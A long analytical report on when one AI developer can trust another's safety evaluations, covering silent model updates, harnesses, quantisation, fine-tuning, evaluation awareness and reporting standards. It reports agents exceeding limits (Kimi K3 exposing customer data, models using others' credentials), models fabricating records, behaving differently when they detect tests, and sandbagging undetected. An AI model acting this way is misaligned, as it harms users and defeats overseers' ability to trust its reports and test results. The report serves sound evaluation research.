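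How closely a protocol can get testers to agree depends on the kind of test. Agreement is easiest on problems with one correct answer. After the institutes corrected their software, their mathematics scores were within 1.6 points of each other. Hacking problems that end in a secret code are just as easy to mark. The protocol has to fix the number of attempts, the length limits and how the software reads the answer.

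Two testers can get nearly the same result on refusal tests if the protocol fixes the judge's exact instructions. This would work best for clear dangers such as biological weapons, and worst for copyright. But testers who use the same wording can still agree on a wrong result. If everyone used the mildest wording in Zhang's experiment, they would all report that Kimi K2.5 failed 3.9% of the time. The protocol therefore also needs a sample of human-marked answers for checking the judge. The same danger appeared when Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's hacking test and reproduced a score that was far too low.

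When an auditor model improvises the test, testers would also have to use the same auditor model, and they should compare models instead of relying on absolute scores. Comparisons are more useful to a developer using a rival's model as a reference than to B, whose 5% limit is an absolute number. For tests of agents, the protocol would need a written definition of success for each task and human markers for doubtful cases.

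UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators and covers the settings testers use to generate answers and the criteria they use to score them. The members plan to address agents next.

Expert attacks are the hardest to standardise, because prescribing every step would remove the improvisation that makes them useful. A second team can replay a jailbreak the first team found and confirm that it works. But if both teams find nothing, they may have missed the same weakness.

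## Whether a result holds after the model or its surroundings change

Suppose A and B agree on a protocol, and B's own run of the 500 requests also finds about 4%. The matching results apply to the system they both tested that week. B will launch some months later with its own tools and instructions, and A will keep changing its model until then. Safety depends partly on the setting, so B has to work out which changes could make the 4% wrong and whether it would notice them.

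| What can change | Who changes it | Whether B would know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A, sometimes under the same model name | Only if A announces it |
| Hidden instructions | A, B or the maker of the harness | B sees its own but perhaps not the others |
| Reasoning effort | B, or A by changing the default | Usually |
| Tools and harness | B | Yes |
| Filters | A, the hosting provider or B | Not always |
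| Host and numerical precision | B chooses the host, and the host chooses the precision | Rarely, for the precision |
| Further training | B | Yes |

### When a model name points to new weights

B calls A's model through an API and gives a model name in each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that A has frozen, while others are aliases that A can redirect to a newer version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced deepseek-chat, an alias of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer that tested the alias once and kept using it would have spent most of that time on models it had never tested.

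Abraham and Bucknall also compared what nine developers make public. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Seven publish safety figures, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated. Even Anthropic reports some dangerous-capability scores as the highest across several internal snapshots. OpenAI's GPT-5 report refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can use the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't state in the report which snapshot produced its figures. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one in the safety report. B might still get that information from A by asking for it in a contract.

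A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest in August 2025 and again in October. Another model played a user in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, mania or pseudoscience. Graders counted harmful replies, such as encouraging a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside support. The balance between harmful and helpful replies reversed in those two months. Customers could at least tell from "latest" in the name that the model may change.

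A dated model name may not be enough to show that a result still holds. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o, acting as a judge, influenced an agent that adapts to its judge. With the same method and the same dated snapshot, the influence averaged 1.18 on the paper's scale over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that somebody updated the model without announcing it. The difference is too large to be chance, but a change in the software that serves the model might also explain it. This is also only a single case.

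A safety result for one version of a model doesn't necessarily hold for the next. In *DelusionEval* (2026), the rate of delusion-linked behaviour rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. A customer that assumed each release was at least as safe as the last would have been wrong about GPT-4o by this measure.

### The same model on another service

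Two companies can serve the same model with different filters. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API doesn't apply that filter. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. A tester who used only the API would have overestimated harmful behaviour on the website for GPT-4o and underestimated it for GPT-5.

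Figures for models with and without safeguards are just as hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a very hard task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did, but the comparison states that condition only for Sol, the older model. B could not apply the 48% to a product that runs with those safeguards on.

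Hosting companies also save money through quantisation, which stores the weights as less precise numbers. Of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that quantisation independently affected a model's refusals, its ability to follow instructions and its willingness to go along with deceptive prompts, and that deception was more sensitive than refusal. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that earlier audits disagree about whether quantisation increases or reduces refusals, and that the direction varies with the model and the method. If A measured 4% at full precision, B cannot tell whether a quantised copy would do better or worse until it runs the requests on that copy.

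### How much the harness matters

When B adds tools, it has to choose a harness. Two large studies seem to disagree about how much that choice matters for safety.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 programming tasks that each contained a trap, such as a request to expose private data or a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Each task also had a harmless version, which showed whether the agent could do the work. Software checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether a secret had reached an outside server. The study covered 11 models and five harnesses in 51 combinations, with four attempts at each task. An agent failed a task if it did harm in any attempt, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt.

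| Model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.4% (OpenCode) | 97.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% (OpenCode) | 43.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) |

GLM-5.3 passed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, so a difference in ability doesn't explain its result. Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for stronger models, because the same task often led to harm in one harness but not in another. The totals support this less clearly, since the totals of only three of the nine stronger models changed more between harnesses than those of the two weaker models. A weak model that fails nine tasks in ten also has little room to vary.

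Hidden instructions explain part of the effect. Codex tells the agent to keep going "until the query is completely resolved", and Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to make internal support files downloadable without a login. The model noted in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but it concluded that the harness's instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking, and it published the files. In another Codex run, Kimi K3 stopped. The researchers had switched off the permission checks in Codex and Claude Code, so the figures describe those harnesses at their most permissive.

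*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, in five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort. Of 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. The model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in failure rates and the harness for only 4.7%. The failure rate in the worst harness was 3.0 percentage points higher than in the best. Many of these failures were omissions, such as a plan that never mentioned collecting a child from school, so the study is weaker evidence about agents under attack.

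ShellBench's results and those of Feng and colleagues agree more closely than their conclusions do. When ShellBench's calculation is applied to the seven models that Feng and colleagues ran in all five harnesses, about 92% of the variation comes from the model, 1% from the harness and 6% from particular pairs of the two. The pair effect is mainly due to GLM-5.3, which did unusually badly in Codex and unusually well in Mini-SWE-agent. Harnesses matter little on average, but B will use one model in one harness, and that pair can be nearly three times as harmful as the pair A tested.

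Harnesses also change how capable a model appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored at best 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

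Reasoning effort had a large effect on Astra's scores in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, and it scored 35.2% with no reasoning. In the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar gap in July, when the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's test of Astra supports the general point. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored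 7.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 measures capability rather than safety, but tests of dangerous capabilities also use harnesses. If A measured hacking skill in a harness that discards the model's reasoning, and B's product keeps that reasoning, A's low score would understate what B's customers could do. One of Anthropic's 2025 tests of OpenAI's models discarded the reasoning in this way.

### Further training by the receiver

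B might also fine-tune A's model, that is, train it further on B's own examples. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could undo safety training. According to the summary in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough for over 90% of attacks to succeed, while the model kept its general abilities. Several studies listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that harmless examples from standard training sets can also weaken refusals.

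Fine-tuning can still severely damage safety in newer models. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training speech-processing models on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. That is the worst case, and the researchers had filtered the recordings to produce this effect, so an ordinary customer's training would probably do less harm.

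*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examined how fine-tuning and reasoning effort interact. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked it questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether it would take resources or access that its task did not need. The figures show the percentage-point change in the rate of acceptable answers, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

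| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

After fine-tuning on data that was 75% harmful, the model looked unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often, and it gave harmful answers to 42% of a separate set of medical questions instead of 2%. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. A customer that tested its fine-tuned model with reasoning on and then switched reasoning off could launch a much worse product than the one it tested.

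Kaplan caused this drift on purpose, in small models, and few businesses would train on such data. A copy he trained only on correct advice refused 79% of 35 harmful requests, compared with 87% for the unmodified model, but the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

### Keeping a result up to date

The first remedy is to tie the result to one exact configuration. Besides the six parts of a complete claim, A would name a snapshot instead of an alias and state the reasoning effort, host and precision. Identifying the weights cryptographically covers only one of these items. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can continue using the version it tested. Abraham and Bucknall see this as evidence that other companies could do the same.

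An expiry date protects B against changes that nobody announced. There appears to be no common rule for how long a safety result stays valid. The DeepSeek alias gives some idea of the timescale. If ten updates arrive at random over nineteen months, the chance of no update is about 59% in one month and 21% in three. A one-year certificate for such an alias would be almost worthless. A year might be reasonable for a true snapshot, where the main reason for a limit would be that people keep finding new jailbreaks.

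Some changes should prompt a new test at once. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for review. A shift in capability or refusals beyond a set threshold, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the hidden instructions, a filter or the tools, would require only disclosure. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they warn that companies may tune their models to the tests that trigger a review. Disclosure alone seems too weak for a change of instructions, given what happened to GLM-5.3 in Codex.

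*Recursive Governance* (2026) has a stricter rule for companies that run agents. When the provider releases a new version of the model, the company suspends the agent until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for higher-risk agents. This would be safe, but B's product would stop working whenever A improved its model. B could avoid most of the downtime by staying on the old snapshot while it tests the new one, as long as A keeps the old one available.

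Testing only the difference costs less than starting again. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between one version and the next as

*D* = the share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes

where an outcome is, for example, answering or refusing. Suppose A's old and new versions each comply with 20 of the 500 requests, but ten of the 20 are different. The failure rate is still 4%, but 20 requests have changed outcome, so *D* is also 4%. B would read the ten new failures first. *RADE* recommends running a fixed list, which makes versions comparable, together with fresh requests that the developer has not seen. *D* does not detect a more dangerous answer to a request that the old version also answered.

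B also has to know how much two runs of an unchanged model differ. Kaplan checked this by sampling every model twice, and he estimates that the smallest drift a test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. With a starting rate of 4% and two independent runs of 500 requests each, that is about four percentage points. B would probably notice a rise to 8% but often miss a rise to 6%, which is already over B's limit. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many requests. Using the same judge model for both versions largely removes the judge's constant biases from the comparison.

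Monitoring can catch changes between tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an outside check that can detect when a provider sends 10% of requests to a different model. The check needs a few hundred requests, costs cents in API charges, and stayed within its false-alarm limit across 26 honest services. *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect service with the official one, and it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the seller money. Both methods detect a swapped model, but a developer relying on another's results would need its own tests to detect a missing filter or a new instruction.

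B may need permission to check A's result. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. In July 2025, when the OpenAI and Anthropic pilot was ending, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. A contract that lets B rely on A's result should therefore give B the right to check it.

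### Developer B adds tools and instructions

Suppose B builds an assistant that reads customers' email and sends replies, and tells it to settle every complaint without involving staff. A tested the model with its standard instructions and no tools. B's instruction resembles the Codex line about persisting until the job is done, so B has a specific reason to doubt that the 4% applies.

B can retest as it would for any difference from A's set-up, but it first runs A's configuration twice to see how much the count varies by itself, then makes its own changes one at a time. If the count stays near 20 with B's instructions and jumps to 45 when B connects the tools, B can look for the cause in the tools. Next, B writes new tasks for the tools, such as an incoming email with a hidden instruction to forward the customer's bank details. Each task needs a harmless version, as in the coding study,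 because otherwise an assistant that can't forward email at all would look careful.

After launch, B needs a rule for each later change.

| Change | What B does |
|---|---|
| A releases a new snapshot | Stays on the old one until the new one passes the 500 requests and the email tasks |
| B rewrites its instructions or adds a tool | Reruns the email tasks and a sample of the 500 requests |
| B lowers the reasoning effort | Reruns everything at the new setting |
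| B moves to another host | Reruns everything there, and asks about filters and precision |
| B fine-tunes the model | Reruns everything with reasoning on and off |
| Six months pass with no known change | Reruns everything, with some new requests |

B can also send 100 randomly chosen requests from the list every week and investigate if nine or more fail. If the true failure rate is 4%, that happens by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 12%, B would see nine or more failures in 86% of weeks. At 6%, B would see that many in only about one week in seven, so weekly checks do not replace the full test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks of this kind, which block an update that fails the customer's own standards.

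### Whether a wide margin is enough

Much of this work would be unnecessary if A's result were so far below B's limit that no ordinary change could close the gap. Some of the evidence supports this. Claude Opus 4.8's highest harm rate in any harness was 28.7%, far below the weaker Qwen3.5-27B's lowest rate of 81.0%. In both harness studies, the choice of model mattered much more than the software around it. Earlier work cited in the 4-bit quantisation paper found that, within certain bounds, random changes to the weights leave a model's average safety intact.

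The margin would have to be very wide, and the measured rate of 4% leaves B almost none. If A's model had instead complied with none of the 500 requests, its true rate would probably be below about 0.8%, and it could rise sixfold before reaching B's 5% limit. The move from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex multiplied GLM-5.3's harm rate by 2.7, so a margin of that size might be enough for a change of harness. It would not be enough for the worst fine-tuning result, in which jailbreak success rose more than eightfold. These multiples come from different tests and may not carry over to refusals, and no study appears to have tested directly how wide a margin has to be.

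A low score on a capability test is an even less reliable safety margin. On Meta's hacking test, better tools eliminated the margin for GPT-4 Turbo but barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such a margin is more convincing when the model is weak in general, not just on one test.

Even the widest margin applies only to the harm that the test measured. None of A's 500 requests gave the model access to a mailbox, so B could not tell from a perfect score whether its assistant would forward a customer's bank details.

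## Whether models behave in tests as they do in use

A's 4% could mislead B even if nobody changed the system after the test, because a model may respond differently to a test than to a customer. Researchers say a model has *evaluation awareness* when its written reasoning, answers or internal numbers distinguish tests from ordinary use, whether or not the model is conscious.

A bare list of 500 harmful requests is probably easy for a model to recognise as a test. If A's model is more careful when it recognises a test, B's customers will get harmful answers more than 4% of the time. If it is less careful, which also happens, B may turn down a model it could have used.

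### How testers detect it

The simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and look for remarks about tests or graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses a separate term, "oversight gaming", for when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Reading the reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

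Testers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study that did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. People scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. But the models answered "test" too often, and the question sometimes made them suspect one. A model that answers correctly may never consider whether it is being tested during its normal work. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

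A third method needs access to the model's internals. A linear probe computes a score from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. Researchers fit the weights on prompts they have labelled as tests or real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that such probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models it examined, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer. A score of 0.7 means that, given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe would identify the test about 70% of the time, which is too unreliable to classify any single prompt. A probe may also respond to something else that differs between the two sets, such as formatting.

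The methods often disagree. *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives this breakdown of the turns in Anthropic's behavioural audits. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
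| Written remarks only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Reading the model's text would have found only 1.1% of turns, about one in seven of those with a clear sign. The internal method found far more, but it missed nearly three quarters of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test.

### Figures for recent models

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model's output expressed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If a developer tests an early version and releases a later one from the same run, the test results may therefore come from a model that recognised tests much less often than the released one.

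The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the newest figures for Claude, taken from Anthropic's system cards. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures are not comparable with those in the Mythos Preview table, which uses a different measure.

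cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, B can't correct a result. If *a* is the share of requests that the model recognises as tests, *t* its failure rate on those and *u* its failure rate on the rest, then

measured rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Suppose A's model recognised 36% of the 500 requests as tests and failed on 1% of those. For its overall failure rate to be 4%, it must have failed on 5.7% of the others, which is over B's limit. If it instead failed on 7% of the requests it recognised, it failed on 2.3% of the others, which is under the limit. B would reach opposite decisions in these two cases, although the overall failure rate is 4% in both. The calculation assumes that the two groups of requests are equally difficult and that real use resembles the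 unrecognised group.

OpenAI's card for Astra warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show. Apollo Research also tested the model and, according to Transformer, a publication about AI, said that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", given the higher rates of awareness. Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model for the same reason.

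### Changing the cue and keeping the task

Experimenters can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by giving it the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment using a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The experimenter added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author describes the work as tentative and tried only one wording on these models because the runs were expensive.

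Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or a wrong one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. The two experiments may be compatible, since a line about measuring agent behaviour comes close to naming the objective. They also used different models, and Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive. Kaplan cites another 2026 study in which reasoning models' remarks about tests had little effect on what they did.

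Researchers can also change the model's internal states. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of suppressing one internal pattern associated with testing in Claude Opus 4.6. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The suppressed pattern might still represent something besides test recognition, such as caution about strange situations.

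Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. It refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but would misbehave on such requests when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was visible in its environment. Most of B's customers would never see that behaviour, but B might if its product scores every email the assistant writes and shows the assistant how the scoring works.

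### Comparing tests with real use

Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests directly with use. They matched a test of whether a coding agent respects warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

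Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Some customers therefore get the behaviour a model shows when it mistakes real use for a test.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, but 61.3% of the time when they inferred that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). An agent that thinks a warning is a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. These percentages alone don't show that wrong guesses caused the failures, but the experiment in which the researchers supplied the objective supports that reading.

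The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and all six models came from one company, so the gap may not run in the same direction elsewhere. In peralice's honeypot, a clearer sign of testing made Fable 5.2 look safer. B therefore can't assume that a test result is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

If the gap between test results and real use were consistent, B could at least compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use too. That helps a developer compare its model with a rival's, but the gap varies widely between models. If two of the six models had both scored 50% in the test, one could have succeeded 60% of the time in use and the other 87%.

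### Short tests and refusal rates

A model can also behave differently in use without recognising that it is being tested, because real customers do things that the test leaves out. Anthropic addressed this problem in its paper of 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the paper's central claim that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

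Anthropic's main objection to refusal rates is that a refusal may be the wrong response. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test, but it would not tell a person in need where to find help. In biology and hacking, many questions have legitimate uses, so Anthropic wants models to answer those and withhold the operational details that would help an attacker. It recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. *RefusalBench* found that nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. If A reported only its results on dangerous prompts, B could end up with a model that also turns away most of its honest customers.

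The other weakness is testing with single prompts, which can miss an intention that appears only over a whole conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative, using questions that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

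This scoring rule changes the numbers a great deal. If a model had an independent 4% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail at least once in 34% of ten-turn conversations. Real turns are not independent, because a persistent user builds on earlier answers. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, reports that Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning appeared to do well on single messages, but 88.30% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. With reasoning on, 43.47% succeeded. A's 4% comes from 500 single messages, so B can learn little from it about how the model responds to a customer who keeps trying.

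The paper also warns that answers can leak into training data and that graders can reward superficial compliance. Its advice to check automated graders against human experts and to document test settings is sound, but a model may still be able to distinguish a longer, better-documented test from real use.

### What only the issuing developer can see

A developer relying on another's evaluation can read the reported failure rate and may receive the full log of requests and answers. But evidence that the model recognised the test is mostly in its reasoning, which companies often keep private, or in its internal states, which can't be examined without the weights. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

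An outside assessor may not be able to check this either. Ivanov guesses that Apollo didn't have access to Claude's internals, which would have ruled out an experiment like Anthropic's suppression of the testing pattern. B would then have to take A's word for both how often the model recognised the test and how often it failed.

B can use an ordinary API to check whether the model responds differently when told it is being tested. It can run the 500 requests twice, adding a line the second time that says they are part of a safety benchmark and what the benchmark measures. If the number of failures fell from 20 to five, the drop would be unlikely to be chance, and B would know that the model's refusals depend on such cues. If the number stayed at 20, B would learn less, because the model might ignore the cue or might already have recognised the requests as a test without it.

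A may not know whether its models behave in tests as they do in use. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its models might recognise evaluations more consistently, and understand the company's monitoring better, than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A could therefore disclose everything it had found and still understate the problem.

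### Making tests more realistic

Developers mainly respond by making tests harder to distinguish from use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added realism measures to the company's tool for automated audits. Anthropic has since built scenarios from real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure. It still reported higher test awareness for Mythos 5.2 in November than for Opus 5 in July. OpenAI says a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so realistic tests need regular replacement.

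OpenAI goes further and rebuilds tests from actual usage. It takes a real conversation, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue from the same point. For an agent, a separate model simulates the tools' responses, based on the recorded responses and a copy of the original files. OpenAI tested Astra this way on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

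Such a test resembles real work much more closely than a list of harmful requests does, but inconsistencies in the imitated tools can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. The test also provides little evidence about rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks would have about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 54,000. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, whose work may not resemble that of an insurance company or a school.

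B's larger difficulty is that outside evaluators generally cannot see real usage data, as OpenAI notes, because user conversations are private. The most realistic evidence is therefore the hardest for others to repeat. With its customers' permission, B could build the same kind of test from their emails, which would match its product better than A's records do. B would have no such emails before launch, so it would first need a small trial with real users.

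A researcher at Redwood Research is unsure whether current methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model a year from now. Because realistic tests may not keep up with models, OpenAI also monitors models' real work and uses auditor agents that keep altering a task until the model misbehaves. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. A failure found this way is worth reporting to B even if the model recognised the test.

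### Tests of what a model can do

Recognition is less of a problem for some capability tests. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the skill whether or not it recognised the simulation. But the 4% figure measures how the model tends to respond, which can change if it recognises the test.

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the test's answers. Those successes show some skill at code-breaking, but they overstate the model's skill at searching. B would have to read the transcripts, or trust that A had, to know which skill the score reflects.

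A low score is harder to interpret, because a model may *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi describes how Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of this. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi doubts that developers can count on this for long, and OpenAI's tests of Astra give the doubt some support. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection, and Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The tests don't show that Astra does this unprompted. The difficulty of catching it matters little for hacking, where Astra already reached OpenAI's Critical level, but much more for any dangerous ability on which a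 model scored low and another developer took the score as reassurance.

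## The standards an exchange of results would need

B may never learn whether A's model underperformed on purpose, but it can ask A to write down what it tested, how it scored the answers and which problems it looked for. Without an agreed form, each developer decides what to include and B has to guess what was left out. Researchers and government institutes have written parts of such a form since 2025. They have made more progress on specifying how to describe a test than on setting how good a result has to be.

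### STREAM

A detailed reporting standard exists for one kind of test, benchmarks of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

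| Group | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which ability the test measures, who might misuse it and how; which scores would show that the model has or lacks it; an example question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and how testers drew out the model's abilities |
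| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why another comparison is better |
| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion, what result would have refuted it, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Most criteria have a minimum and a full-credit level. A developer meets the minimum on test size by giving the number of questions it used. If it used only part of a longer test, it earns full credit by also giving the length of the full test and explaining how it chose the subset. All the information must be in one document. A developer may leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

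The criterion about which scores matter would probably help B most. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of an undergraduate science student, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skill. A higher score means only that more testing is needed. If A had chosen the 60% threshold after seeing its model's score, B could place much less trust in the conclusion.

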